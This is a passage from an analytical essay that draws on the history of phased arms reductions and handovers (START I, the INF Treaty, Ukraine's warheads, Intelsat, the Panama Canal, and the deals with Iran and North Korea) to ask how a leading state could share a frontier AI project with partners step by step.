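An undated promise is worth less the longer its receiver expects to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the American monopoly immediately was worth 100 to the Soviet government, and that each year of delay reduced that value by 20 per cent. The promise would be worth 33 if the United States kept it in five years and 11 if it took ten. If the Soviet Union could end the monopoly itself in four years by building a bomb, that would be worth 41, less the cost of building it. This ignores the dangers of an arms race and the chance that the United States would never keep its promise, but it suggests why partners with a good alternative would not wait long for an undated step.

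A fixed date would have solved this problem but created another. If the United States had promised to destroy its bombs by 1950, it would have had to do so even if inspectors were still waiting at the Soviet border. It was reasonable to make the last step depend on working safeguards, but nobody said what would count as working. A better plan might have named conditions that both sides could observe, such as a completed uranium survey and a certain number of inspectors at work, and set a deadline for destroying the bombs once those conditions were met.

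Under the majority's plan, the UN commission would also decide when each stage was complete. The United States would therefore not make this decision alone, but the Soviet Union had little reason to trust a body whose members had just backed the American plan by ten votes to none. The United States would not have trusted a body whose decisions the Soviet Union could veto.

The episode provides much less evidence about whether small steps can build trust, because the two sides never tried any. The 1945 declaration had proposed a series of limited tasks, each completed before the next began. Baruch's plan put all the stages into a single treaty and made most disclosures depend on ratification. The governments therefore had to agree on the hardest steps before taking the easiest ones, which removed the main advantage of dividing the handover into stages.

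The United States published the basic science of the bomb in the Smyth report in August 1945, but it did this to inform the public and asked for nothing in return. It would have come closer to Osgood's approach by announcing a postponement of the Bikini tests, or a pause of a few months in making bombs, and inviting Moscow to respond with a concession of its own choosing. The United States could have reversed either step, and would have kept the bombs it already had. Stalin might have responded by admitting a few inspectors, or he might have used the time to work on his own bomb.

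## What did the phased nuclear reductions achieve?

The stages that the United States offered in 1946 never began, but four decades later it and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and both did so by the deadline. President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave each side three years from 1 June 1988 to eliminate its own. According to the overview *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union eliminated its last declared SS-20, a missile that could reach all of Western Europe, on 11 May 1991.

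The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missile systems as the United States. The encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty* lists 1,846 Soviet systems and 846 American ones. Both countries ended with none of these systems, which was probably easier to defend at home than unequal ceilings would have been.

Article IV of the treaty (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *INF Treaty Text*) required both sides to start reducing as soon as it came into force and to continue throughout each phase, so neither could wait until the last month to see what the other would do. They also exchanged detailed data, and inspectors visited sites to check it. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), inspections ended on 31 May 2001, ten years after the deadline for destroying the missiles, so a side that had kept some back would have risked discovery long after the last step.

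The INF Treaty required the two governments to destroy the missiles and launchers it banned, but not the warheads, which they could adapt for other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The ban ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew (NTI, *INF Treaty*). A government that wanted such missiles again would have had to build new ones.

### The three phases of START I

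The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) covered long-range weapons: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four became parties through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, and the treaty came into force in December 1994.

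Each side started with a little over 10,000 warheads under START I's counting rules. The treaty set the same ceilings for both, to be reached in three phases (NTI, *START I Treaty*).

| Deadline after entry into force | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Warheads in total | Warheads on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 5 years | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 7 years | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

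The phases limited how far a side that kept its word could fall behind one that cheated. If one side had reached the second ceiling on time while the other stayed at the first, the honest side would have had 7,950 warheads, 1,200 fewer than the other. If the other side had instead cheated in the third phase, the honest side would have had 6,000 warheads, 1,950 fewer than the other. With a single deadline at the end of the seven years, the gap could have been more than 4,000.

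The last reduction was larger than the one before it, which would normally make cheating more tempting at the end. But the treaty was to last 15 years, so the ceilings and inspections would continue for eight years after the final reduction deadline, and the parties could extend the treaty five years at a time.

The final limits also included a ceiling of 154 on heavy intercontinental missiles, which only the Soviet Union had. The interim phases had no separate ceiling for these, but a side letter kept Moscow from leaving the most feared part of its arsenal until last. According to FAS's *START* (1991), a fact sheet on the treaty, the Soviet government agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 missile launchers a year for seven years. That would cut the original 308 launchers to 154.

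### Counting and checking

Warheads are small and easy to hide, so the negotiators mostly counted larger objects, such as missiles. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and a government's warhead total depended on how many missiles of each type it had deployed. If a missile was taken out of its silo but stayed on the base, it still counted as being in the silo.

The warhead count followed a convention and could be well below the real number. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight and could carry up to 16. The two governments seem to have preferred a rough number they could both check, since neither could verify an exact one.

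The two sides also restricted their own forces to make them easier to count. They had to base road-mobile missiles in areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers per area, and put a unique identifier on every mobile missile. The treaty gave each side several ways to detect cheating.

| What one side might do | How the other side could find out |
|---|---|
| Declare false numbers at the start | Baseline inspections of the declared sites |
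| Change the numbers later without admitting it | Notifications, regular data updates and inspections to check them |
| Put extra warheads on a missile | Re-entry vehicle inspections of deployed missiles |
| Assemble mobile missiles in secret | Continuous monitoring at production plants and suspect-site inspections |
| Pretend to destroy a launcher or close a base | Elimination and close-out inspections |
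| Use a closed site again | Inspections of formerly declared sites |
| Hide what a new missile can do | Technical data broadcast during flight tests, with recordings handed over afterwards |

Each side had to notify the other of weapon movements, flight tests, planned eliminations and changes in the number of weapons it held. Communication centres in the two countries handled these messages, and the receiving side had to acknowledge each one within an hour. Up to seven times a year, either side could also ask the other to display certain weapons in the open. For example, the other side would have 12 hours to roll its bombers at a chosen air base out of their hangars so that satellites could see them.

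The parties accepted some secrecy. For instance, each could encrypt or encapsulate the data from up to 11 missile tests a year. A permanent joint commission dealt with disputes and matters the negotiators had not foreseen. In July 2001 it reached its Agreement No. 45, which changed a limit on launchers at space launch sites.

A weapon generally counted toward the limits until its owner had eliminated it by the agreed procedures, even if it was in storage. Governments had to destroy mobile missiles and cut up bombers at designated facilities, and destroy silos in place. They could eliminate missiles from silos and submarines by any method that left the missile unable to serve its original purpose. The rules did not require governments to destroy warheads, so either government could reverse part of its reductions by putting stored warheads on its remaining missiles, but it could not quickly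 replace a demolished silo.

### What if the other side stopped?

START I had no clause allowing one party to pause its reductions because the other had missed a ceiling. A government that suspected cheating could take the matter to the joint commission. If it was ahead of schedule, it could also slow its own reductions while it watched the other side's, because the treaty fixed only the ceiling at the end of each phase.

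A more drastic option was an "operational dispersal", in which a country moved its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases. During a dispersal, which could last indefinitely, the country could suspend inspections, most notifications and the elimination of its own weapons. This provision was presumably for military crises, not for ordinary disputes about compliance. It meant that neither side had to keep disarming under threat of attack.

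Either party could also withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The inspections and data would probably have given it some warning before then. A party that withdrew would have kept the forces it had not yet destroyed, which would have amounted to at least several thousand warheads at any point in the schedule.

Both countries announced in December 2001 that they had reached START I's final limits. It's harder to know how much the phases contributed. The two governments agreed on every ceiling before making the first cut, so they didn't accept later phases because earlier ones had succeeded. Dismantling thousands of weapons safely also takes years, so they would have needed a schedule even if they had trusted each other completely. START I is good evidence that phases can protect parties while they carry out a bargain, but it provides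 little evidence about whether phases can create the trust needed to make one.

Like START I, Baruch's plan put all its stages into one treaty. But START I set a deadline and a numerical limit for each stage, and no committee had to decide that one stage was complete before the next could begin. This was possible because inspectors were already working during the first phase. In 1946, by contrast, the quarrel was partly over whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

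### Ukraine gives up its warheads

Ukraine's case was far more one-sided. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine at the end of 1991. The Kyiv Independent gives 1,514 to 2,156 strategic warheads, plus 2,800 to 4,200 shorter-range ones. The shorter-range warheads went to Russia first. The Ukrainian parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would become non-nuclear, and Ukraine promised in the Lisbon Protocol to give up the strategic weapons. But it first wanted to settle several questions, including what it would get in return.

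Months of talks between Ukraine and Russia failed to settle these questions. Both sides welcomed the United States into the talks, Russia because it knew that Washington also wanted the weapons out of Ukraine, and Ukraine because it expected American officials to help it get a better deal (Brookings, 2016). Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed the resulting Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994.

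The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (National Security Archive, 1994) set out a first exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine nuclear reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian representatives would watch the Russians dismantle the warheads. The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance for Russian uranium, so that Russia could pay for the transport, dismantling and fuel.

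This was a small exchange of the kind Schelling recommended. If Russia had taken the first 200 warheads and sent no fuel, Ukraine would have lost about a tenth of its strategic warheads and could have stopped there. If Ukraine had taken the fuel and sent no warheads, Russia would have lost some uranium and an American advance payment. Each side could tell fairly easily whether the other had delivered.

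The statement was much vaguer about the rest. All the warheads would go to Russia "in the shortest possible time", Ukraine would receive fuel over the same period, and it would eliminate its strategic arms within START I's seven years. Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* reported that many details were secret, including when most of the warheads would leave. The exchange nevertheless went faster than the seven-year limit required, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, less than two and a half years after the signing.

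### What were the assurances worth?

Besides fuel and money, the United States and Russia promised Ukraine security assurances in return for the warheads. They would give these assurances once START I was in force and Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. Britain was prepared to give the same ones. The three governments formally gave the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, when many of the warheads were still in Ukraine.

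They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests. They did not promise to defend it. The Trilateral Statement offered help only through the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto, and only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) calls the guarantees ineffective, because Russia violated its commitments and the other signatories did too little to stop it. The second criticism is fair if it means that the United States and Britain should have done more, but they had promised to do little.

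The two halves of the bargain had very different results. Ukraine gave Russia warheads in instalments and received fuel in return, and either side could stop if the other did. The assurances were not phased and had no end date. After June 1996, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold and relied on Russia's willingness to keep a promise it could break without penalty. Russia did not seize any Ukrainian territory for nearly 20 years, but it is difficult to say how much of that restraint came from the promise and how much from having no reason to break it.

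A leading state would probably want to compare itself with the superpowers in 1991, strong states that gave something up. Its partners should pay more attention to Ukraine's case, because they would be in a similar position if they closed their own programmes in return for a promise of votes.

### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

Ukraine gave up less than the size of the arsenal suggests if it could never have fired the missiles. Today in History's *Clinton and Yeltsin Sign Nuclear Pact*, an unsigned popular account, states that Ukraine lacked the launch codes and technical infrastructure to use them. The 1994 annex gives this some support because it left Russia to service the warheads and keep them safe, which suggests that Ukraine depended on Russian specialists even for weapons on its own bases.

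But launch codes are better at preventing a quick unauthorised launch than at stopping a state that has the weapon, skilled engineers and several years to work on it. Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles. To turn the missiles into its own deterrent, Ukraine would have had to bypass or replace the Soviet controls, set up its own command system and learn to maintain the warheads, despite American and Russian opposition. It most likely had no usable deterrent in 1994, but it might have been able to build one at great cost.

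Keeping the weapons would also have damaged Ukraine's foreign relations. Brookings' *The Trilateral Process* argues that the Trilateral Statement removed a major obstacle to normal relations with the United States and the West. Ukraine was newly independent and in an economic crisis, so it had good reasons to value this. The 2022 invasion shows that the security assurances were a poor substitute for whatever protection the weapons might have given, but given these benefits, it doesn't prove that Ukraine should have kept them.

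The warheads gave Ukraine leverage in the negotiations even if it could not launch them, because Russia and the United States both wanted them gone. A partner that held an encrypted copy of the leader's model weights would have much less leverage, because the leader could keep using another copy.

### What followed START I

The next treaty, START II, would have cut each side's warheads further in two phases, but it never came into force. Russia announced its withdrawal on 14 June 2002, partly because, as NTI notes, the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

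By then the two governments had signed the much looser Moscow Treaty. It capped warheads at 1,700 to 2,200 but had no intermediate phases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States wanted to reduce at its own pace and be able to return warheads to its deployed forces. Either side could leave on three months' notice. The treaty relied on START I for inspections, but START I expired in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty was due to end.

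New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, restored inspections and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026) and never resumed. The two countries still extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after relations had collapsed over the war in Ukraine.

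Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, although both countries said they were still observing the limits. Limits can evidently outlast inspections for a while if neither side urgently wants to exceed them. But each government had less and less evidence about the other, and political support for the treaty was weakening.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. This would have required little of either side, but Donald Trump did not accept the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, arguing that a treaty with only one other nuclear power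 was no longer appropriate. Russian officials replied that Britain and France should be included too.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes the wording as modest and non-committal. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported. The Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue working on the subject but had not yet planned three-way consultations, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков*.

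The reductions have lasted longer than most of the agreements. The United States and Russia each have about 1,700 warheads deployed on strategic weapons, according to estimates cited by Fox News, compared with more than 10,000 each in 1990 under START I's counting rules. The two figures were counted differently, but the drop is clearly large. Both countries have more warheads in storage and could deploy some of them without building anything new. The treaties achieved a large cut that would be expensive to reverse completely, but they did not create a lasting obligation.

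### The conditions that helped

The superpowers could accept equal ceilings because their nuclear forces were roughly equal. Neither had to give up a large lead, and each gained about as much security from the other's cuts as it lost from its own. A leader in AI and its partners could not use the same formula. Equal ceilings on computing power, for example, might require the leader to give up most of its capacity while the partners gave up nothing.

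The INF Treaty shows that a side with more weapons will sometimes accept much larger cuts, but the Soviet Union was only giving up an advantage in one class of missile. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and notes that China has less reason to accept limits. A country that is behind may see any freeze as a way of keeping it there, and an AI leader's partners might object to closing their programmes for the same reason.

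The treaties were also easier to verify because they dealt with large objects. A silo is visible from space, a submarine takes years to build, and inspectors can watch a crew cut the wings off a bomber. Large data centres have some of these properties, but a copy of model weights has none, and destroying one copy in front of an inspector would prove nothing about the others. The closest equivalent to model weights in the nuclear treaties is the warhead, which negotiators chose to count indirectly and did not require anyone to destroy.

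START I could also proceed slowly. It came into force more than three years after it was signed and then allowed seven years for the reductions. A few hundred hidden missiles would not have given either side a decisive advantage during that period, so inspectors could find a problem months late and still be in time to respond. By contrast, an AI leader might train several generations of more capable models in seven years. A lead that was small at the first step could be overwhelming by the third, even if the leader had fully complied with the schedule.

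Each superpower still had 6,000 accountable warheads at the end of START I, enough to deter an attack even from a rival that had cheated. Neither ever had to depend on the other's good faith for its safety. The leader in AI would have some similar protection. If it shared a copy of its model's weights, it would lose its lead but still have the model, unless it also gave up control of the computers that ran it.

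## Which phased handovers were completed, and which were abandoned?

The two main parties to START I were about equally strong, and each kept thousands of warheads. An AI leader would be more like a stronger party that promises to give something up over several years and could stop at any point. The United States has been in roughly that position at least four times. It handed over the management of Intelsat, a satellite organisation, and later the Panama Canal. Its agreements with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, under which it would relax pressure in return for nuclear restraint, both collapsed.

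The same four questions are useful for each case. Was the thing the United States had promised to give up becoming more or less valuable to it? Did American law bind the United States to the schedule? Could the weaker side retaliate? Did the government change before the schedule was complete?

### Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 as a partnership to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States, which was far ahead in the technology, took part through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had authorised two years earlier. The founding treaty gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). COMSAT had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

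COMSAT also managed the system, and no decision could pass without its votes. On 14 kinds of important decision, such as budgets and the type of satellite, it needed support from partners whose quotas totalled at least 12.5 per cent, which meant at least two other members. If they did not agree within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so COMSAT could then go ahead without the Europeans. New members would dilute everyone's quota, but the treaty limited their combined share to 17 per cent, so they could not reduce COMSAT's quota below about 50.6 per cent.

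The United States had promised to renegotiate these terms, but not to give up control. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and it had to consider keeping the interim ones. The members were to aim for new rules by January 1970, but the old rules would continue until the new ones took effect, so COMSAT benefited from delay. The new agreement came into force in February 1973, three years after the target date.

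Its terms, in a copy kept by the Government of Malta, were much less favourable to COMSAT. No member of the new board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however large its investment. Important decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40 per cent, COMSAT could still block the first route alone, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second, so it had lost its veto.

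The agreement also set dates for the end of COMSAT's management. COMSAT would stay on under a contract for up to six years, during which it still negotiated and placed all satellite contracts (COMSAT, 1974). Intelsat's secretary general could observe the main negotiations but had no authority to supervise the company. A director general with that authority would take office by the end of 1976, and Intelsat would have its permanent management in place within six years.

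| | August 1964 | February 1973 | End of 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMSAT's share | 61.0% | Depends on its use of the system | 25.1% (in March) |
| COMSAT's votes | Equal to its share | At most 40% | Roughly in line with its share |
| Can it block a major decision alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Who manages the system? | COMSAT | COMSAT, under contract | Intelsat's own staff |

The contract expired on 31 December 1978, a few weeks before the six years were up. According to COMSAT's *Satellite Pathways* (1979), Intelsat had by then taken over the two control centres that COMSAT had run for it. COMSAT kept some specialised work, including laboratory services, but as a supplier to the director general.

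Its share fell partly because the permanent agreement used a formula that tied investment to use, and other countries were using the satellites more. This meant nobody had to persuade Washington to sell a few more per cent each year. The United States also moved some of its own traffic elsewhere. COMSAT (1978), an anniversary booklet, records that calls between Alaska and the rest of the country moved to a domestic satellite system in 1973, and calls to Hawaii followed in 1976.

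COMSAT's share of Intelsat shrank while the system grew much larger. At the end of 1978, the company was leasing 6,623 half-circuits, each one end of a two-way link. That was about 26 per cent of the total, but more than ten times the entire capacity of Intelsat's first satellite, which could carry 240 calls.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the historical study behind its proposal for a joint AI project, explains that the United States agreed to this because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. The US government wanted a working system quickly, and wanted to choose its design while the choice was still open. European governments wanted a better deal later, when they would have more bargaining power. The United States therefore traded influence it expected to lose for control over the early decisions. It got the high-orbit satellites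 it preferred, and the system covered the whole world by 1969, just as the talks on permanent arrangements began.

The weaker side had little power to retaliate at first. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they did not have the technology. They did have some leverage, because an international call needs a ground station at both ends, and the United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies. By the late 1970s, the Europeans were developing their own satellites and launcher.

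The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 partly constrained the United States. It made building the system with other countries national policy, but did not specify how much control they should have. The promise survived the change from President Johnson to President Nixon and two more changes after that. By Nixon's time, breaking it would have given the United States a few more years of control over a system that other countries were increasingly able to do without. Forethought warns that the same trade might not appeal to a country that expected its lead to grow.

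### The Panama Canal

President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties in September 1977. The *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977* set a deadline of noon on 31 December 1999 for handing over the canal. The second treaty made the canal permanently neutral and had no end date.

When the treaties took effect in October 1979, the American government of the Canal Zone ceased to exist and Panama took over jurisdiction there. The United States kept jurisdiction over its own citizens for another 30 months, according to Country Studies, and kept the main responsibility for defending the canal until the end of 1999.

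A new American agency, the Panama Canal Commission, ran the canal in the meantime. Its board had five Americans and four Panamanians. The administrator was to be an American with a Panamanian deputy until the end of 1989, and a Panamanian with an American deputy after that. The treaty also called for more Panamanians at every level of the workforce, to prepare Panama to run the canal by itself.

This schedule was gradual in training and staffing, but much less so in control. The board had five American members and four Panamanian members until the last day, after which Panama had complete control. The United States formally appointed every member, including those Panama proposed. The administrator after 1990 was Panamanian but still answered to this board.

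Later administrations did not renege, even though a leader should be most tempted to do so when the final step is large. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaties and could have tried to overturn them as president, but he left them in force for all eight years of his presidency.

The Panama Canal handover was completed partly because the law made it hard to reverse. Carter won Senate approval in 1978 with one vote more than the required two-thirds, and Congress then wrote the arrangement into statute. The federal code, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *Title 22*, makes the canal commission's authority subject to the 1977 treaty. A president who wanted to keep the canal would have had to break the treaty and ask Congress to rewrite the statute.

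The canal was also worth less to the United States than it had been. The navy's largest aircraft carriers had been too wide for the locks since the 1940s, and many of the biggest oil tankers could not use them either. The canal was still valuable for trade, but the United States didn't need to own it for its ships to pass through. The neutrality treaty protected their passage and gave the United States the right to act to keep the canal open. The Heritage Foundation's *Panama*, a critical analysis written before the Senate voted, expressed doubt that this right would mean much once Panama controlled all the land around the canal.

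Panama was militarily weak, but it could have made keeping the canal unpleasant for the United States. In 1964, more than 20 people had died in riots over Panama's right to fly its flag in the Canal Zone. A canal that depends on locks, dams and a large local workforce is hard to run against the wishes of the country around it. Reneging on the handover would also have damaged American relations with the rest of Latin America, where American control of the canal was widely resented.

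The clearest test came in December 1989, when President George H. W. Bush invaded Panama to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and gave the protection of the canal treaties as one of his reasons. American soldiers controlled the country, and the treaty required the canal to have a Panamanian administrator from 1 January 1990, less than two weeks later. Bush could easily have asked for a delay, but Fernando Manfredo, the Panamanian deputy, took over as acting administrator that day, and Gilberto Guardia became the permanent one in September. The new Panamanian government was friendly to Washington, which made it easier to comply, but the United States clearly had the power not to.

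The United States handed the canal over to Panama on the last day of 1999, as promised, but it could still take the canal back by force. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump said that the United States was taking the canal back, though he did not say how. Panama gained ownership, revenue and day-to-day control, but its possession still depended partly on American restraint.

### The nuclear agreement with Iran

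In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other governments would lift or suspend their main nuclear sanctions only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had confirmed that Iran had completed a list of physical steps.

The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken these steps, and sanctions relief began the same day. Iran could then sell more oil and use tens of billions of dollars that had been frozen abroad. Requiring Iran to act first protected the United States from giving relief in return for nothing, but it also meant that Iran had dismantled much of its programme before it found out how long the relief would last.

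The Iranian steps differed in how easily Iran could undo them.

| Iran's step | How reversible was it? |
|---|---|
| Put about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges into storage | Easily: they stayed in Iran under IAEA seal |
| Sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia | Iran could not recall it, but could enrich more |
| Removed the core of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete | Hard: Iran had still not started the reactor when Israel bombed the site in June 2025 |
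| Accepted wider inspections | Iran could end the access, but not take back what inspectors had already learned |

Together these measures increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. American officials thought of this as the time they would have to respond if Iran cheated. It also measured how long Iran would need to rebuild its leverage if the United States withdrew.

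By the spring of 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits agreed in 2015. Iran had slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance twice in 2016 and corrected this both times. The IAEA was still assessing whether Iran had any undeclared nuclear material. In April 2018, Israel revealed an archive of documents showing that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. The archive was a good reason to keep inspecting, but it did not show that Iran had broken the 2015 limits.

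President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions in two stages by November. He objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, neither of which Iran had agreed to limit. Iran's compliance did not protect the agreement once a new US government wanted different terms.

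American law made the withdrawal easy. The agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, because President Obama did not have the votes for a treaty. He suspended the sanctions laws with waivers that he or his successor had to renew every few months. The administration was not due to ask Congress to repeal those laws until October 2023. The most durable American concession was therefore due years after Iran had made most of its major ones.

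American economic pressure on Iran, which the United States had given up under the deal, also remained effective. Supporters of the deal had expected other countries to tire of sanctions, and European governments did oppose their return, but European companies left Iran to keep their access to the American financial system. Iran's oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day to well under 1 million.

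Iran could retaliate only slowly. It stayed within the limits for another year, waiting for Europe to compensate it. In July 2019, it exceeded the cap on its uranium stockpile, and in 2021 it cut back inspections and began enriching to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions that September. The retaliation left the United States facing a more advanced programme than the one the deal had limited, but it came too late to deter Trump in 2018, and Iran suffered heavily for it.

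### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could make plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and to organise the construction of two modern reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. It aimed to finish the new reactors by 2003. Both governments also agreed to move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

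The most valuable steps were scheduled last. North Korea would account for the plutonium it had already made only when much of the first new reactor was complete, and would then receive the main nuclear components. Its existing spent fuel would leave the country while the first reactor was being completed, and it would finish dismantling its old plants only when the second reactor was ready.

This order made the agreement easy to start, since neither government had to give up its main leverage at once. Both kept that leverage for years, because the old fuel stayed in North Korea in sealed containers and the American side could hold back the reactor components. After any long delay, the two governments would have only a freeze and some oil, and they would be very suspicious of each other.

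Work on the reactors fell years behind schedule. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, oil deliveries were often late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. George W. Bush's administration confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its small reactor and made plutonium from the stored fuel. It tested a bomb in 2006.

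Under the agreement, inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years, and North Korea made no plutonium there during that time. Two larger, half-built reactors deteriorated so badly that North Korea never completed them, so even the freeze was partly irreversible. But the freeze did not cover hidden uranium work, and neither side reached the steps that would have made it hard to back out.

Like the agreement with Iran, the Agreed Framework was not a treaty, and the White House had to ask a hostile Congress every year to fund oil shipments to North Korea. North Korea was far better placed to retaliate than Iran because it already had spent fuel and could restart its weapons programme within months. The agreement collapsed despite that threat, perhaps because the Bush administration thought North Korea was already cheating.

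### What separated the completed cases from the others?

The table below gives greatly simplified answers to the four questions, particularly in the first column, where the "asset" in the last two cases is the economic and diplomatic pressure that the United States promised to relax.

| | Value of the asset to the United States | Binding in American law? | Could the weaker side retaliate? | Did the government change? | Result |
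|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Falling | Partly | Not much at first, more later | Yes | Completed |
| Panama Canal | Falling | Yes | Yes, by disrupting the canal | Yes | Completed |
| Iran | Roughly steady | No | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Abandoned by the United States in 2018 |
| North Korea | Roughly steady | No | Yes, within months | Yes | Collapsed in 2002–03 |

Changes of government alone cannot explain the failures, because the completed handovers survived several of them. The weaker side's ability to retaliate does not explain the pattern either, since Iran and North Korea could both do more harm to American interests than Intelsat's European members could in 1964.

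The first two columns fit the results better, but four cases are too few to separate the two. The cases are well known and were chosen partly because they ended differently, so they can show how a phased handover might survive or fail, but the even split between successes and failures doesn't indicate how often handovers succeed. A different selection might also weaken the pattern. For example, the Senate approved the INF Treaty, but the United States still left it in 2019.

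The law may also matter less than it seems to. Presidents find it easier to get a binding treaty through the Senate when the country is giving up something it already expects to lose. The canal's falling value may therefore explain both why the Senate approved the treaty and why later presidents kept to it. But the close vote suggests that this was only part of the reason. Many senators still thought the canal was worth keeping, and once the treaty was in force, their successors would have had to undo it to keep the canal.

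The handovers also differed in what would happen if a president did nothing. In Panama, the treaty and the American agency's authority were set to expire at noon on a fixed date. COMSAT's management contract also had an end date, so a reluctant president would have had to act publicly to stop either handover. Sanctions relief for Iran, by contrast, would lapse unless the president kept signing waivers. Intelsat's interim rules had similarly favoured delay, and that part of its schedule ran three years late.

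Panama's handover could follow fixed dates because neither side had to inspect the other's secret facilities before the next step. The agreements with Iran and North Korea had to depend on inspections, since an automatic schedule would have rewarded those countries even if they cheated. An agreement could combine the two approaches by having a step take effect automatically once inspectors confirm certain facts. The stronger side would then have to act to stop the step, rather than to allow it. A government determined to break its promise could still do so, but it could not let the promise lapse by doing nothing.

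## What would the steps be in a frontier AI project, and can they be checked?

Partners in an AI project could not be as sure that they had received everything as Panama was when it took over the canal, because the leader could give them access to a good model and keep a better one for itself. Each step therefore needs a way for the partners to check what they have received, and for the leader to check what the partners have done in return.

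### Published plans

No published plan appears to divide an AI handover into steps. The closest is an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper instead proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The appendix describes how the two countries might reach such an agreement in four stages, with two more for what comes afterwards. It presents this path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

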